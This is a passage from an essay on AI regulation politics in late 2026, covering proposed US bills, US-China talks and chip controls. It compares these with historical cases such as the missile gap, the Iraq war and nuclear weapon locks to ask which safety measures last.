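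The November elections gave supporters of regulation a better chance. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. That figure combines fear of AI with anger about local electricity and water, so it doesn't show how many voted to prevent extinction. The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, so any new law will probably need Trump's agreement or a very broad coalition.

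The proposals differ greatly in strength. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two of them. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that under a draft Anthropic has circulated, the government would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model. It could do so only for a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

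The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what counts as an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line. The US treasury secretary said Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China's account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but Washington had not published its own account by the next day, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

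| Step in 2026 | Legal force by early December |
|---|---|
| Security Council briefing, 23 September | None; speeches and appeals |
| US–China incident channel, September | Agreement between leaders; key terms undefined |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary, with dates but no penalties |
| Federal Trade Commission investigation of AI companies | Can compel evidence under existing law; creates no new safety rules |
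| Statement on military AI, 19 November | None |
| FRONTIER Act and rival bills | None until Congress passes them |
| US limits on access to advanced chips, November | Binding |

The binding step came about for a different reason. In November the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries, and it restricted trade with seven Southeast Asian companies. Lau and colleagues link the pressure for tighter controls to a spying scandal around the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The controls may slow some Chinese developers, but they place no safety requirements on American ones and could make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate.

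### When attention made things worse

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that it was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles and that the United States was ahead. The American build-up continued anyway and eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Alarm about nuclear attack had helped increase the number of weapons that could start or widen a nuclear war.

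The claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, used to justify the 2003 invasion, did much greater harm. The attacks of 11 September 2001, and the anthrax letters that killed five people that autumn, had made Americans afraid of terrorists with unconventional weapons. President Bush warned in 2002 that the country could not wait for proof that might come as a mushroom cloud. No stockpiles turned up. By the time American troops left in 2011, the monitoring group Iraq Body Count had recorded more than 100,000 violent civilian deaths.

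The war had other causes besides fear of these weapons. Some officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years, and one of them, Paul Wolfowitz, said afterwards that the government had emphasised the weapons because everyone could agree on that reason. But the fear made the war much easier to justify. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney had argued that the government should treat even a 1% chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty. This argument applies Jonathan Schell's reasoning about extinction to a smaller danger, and it has the same flaw.

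People also feared the wrong source. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial and some experts doubt the case. By then, biodefence spending had grown several times over, and more laboratories were working with dangerous organisms. Some of that work was useful, but the expansion also gave more people access to the kind of material in the letters.

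### A safeguard that few people discussed

In late 1960 members of a congressional committee visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, some guarded by a single American soldier. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with them, knew that engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, were developing a lock that would stop anyone from arming a bomb without a code. The visitors took the idea to Washington, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The public had almost no part in this because most of the details were secret.

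The measure succeeded because it was cheap, an expert already had a design, and one president could order it. It didn't require anyone to give up a weapon. It made unauthorised use less likely, though nobody can say by how much.

Secrecy also meant that outsiders could not tell whether such safeguards worked. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, later claimed that for years the Air Force had set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would not delay a launch. The Air Force has disputed this. If Blair was right, a safeguard that seemed sound to officials in Washington provided no protection, and there was no public pressure to fix it.

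### When attention led to lasting measures

These cases are few and famous, so we can't estimate a success rate from them. The measures that lasted have some things in common, and the first is a specific demand. Governments knew exactly what "stop testing in the atmosphere" and "eliminate these missiles" required, and other countries could check whether they had complied. Preparing for the next pandemic, by contrast, involves hundreds of separate tasks, and a government can abandon most of them without anybody noticing.

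Lasting measures also required few concessions from the people who had to agree, or came when those people already wanted to agree. The test ban still allowed underground testing, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons. The freeze would have stopped a build-up that Reagan believed in, and he still opposed it after a million people demonstrated in New York. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to halt AI development, since the companies and governments involved expect to lose money and power by stopping. They would lose much less by accepting outside audits and reporting incidents.

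Measures also fared better when they did not depend on continuing public interest. The missile treaty and the NIH rules survived because somebody had a legal duty to carry them out after public attention faded. Biden's order on AI had legal force but could not survive a change of president. Money and staff matter as much as passing a law, as the empty pandemic office shows.

Finally, the public needs evidence that outsiders can test. Independent scientists could measure strontium-90 in a child's tooth, whereas voters had to take the government's word about Iraq's weapons. The auditors that AI companies have promised to hire could provide testable evidence if they can publish their findings and the companies can't fire them for it.
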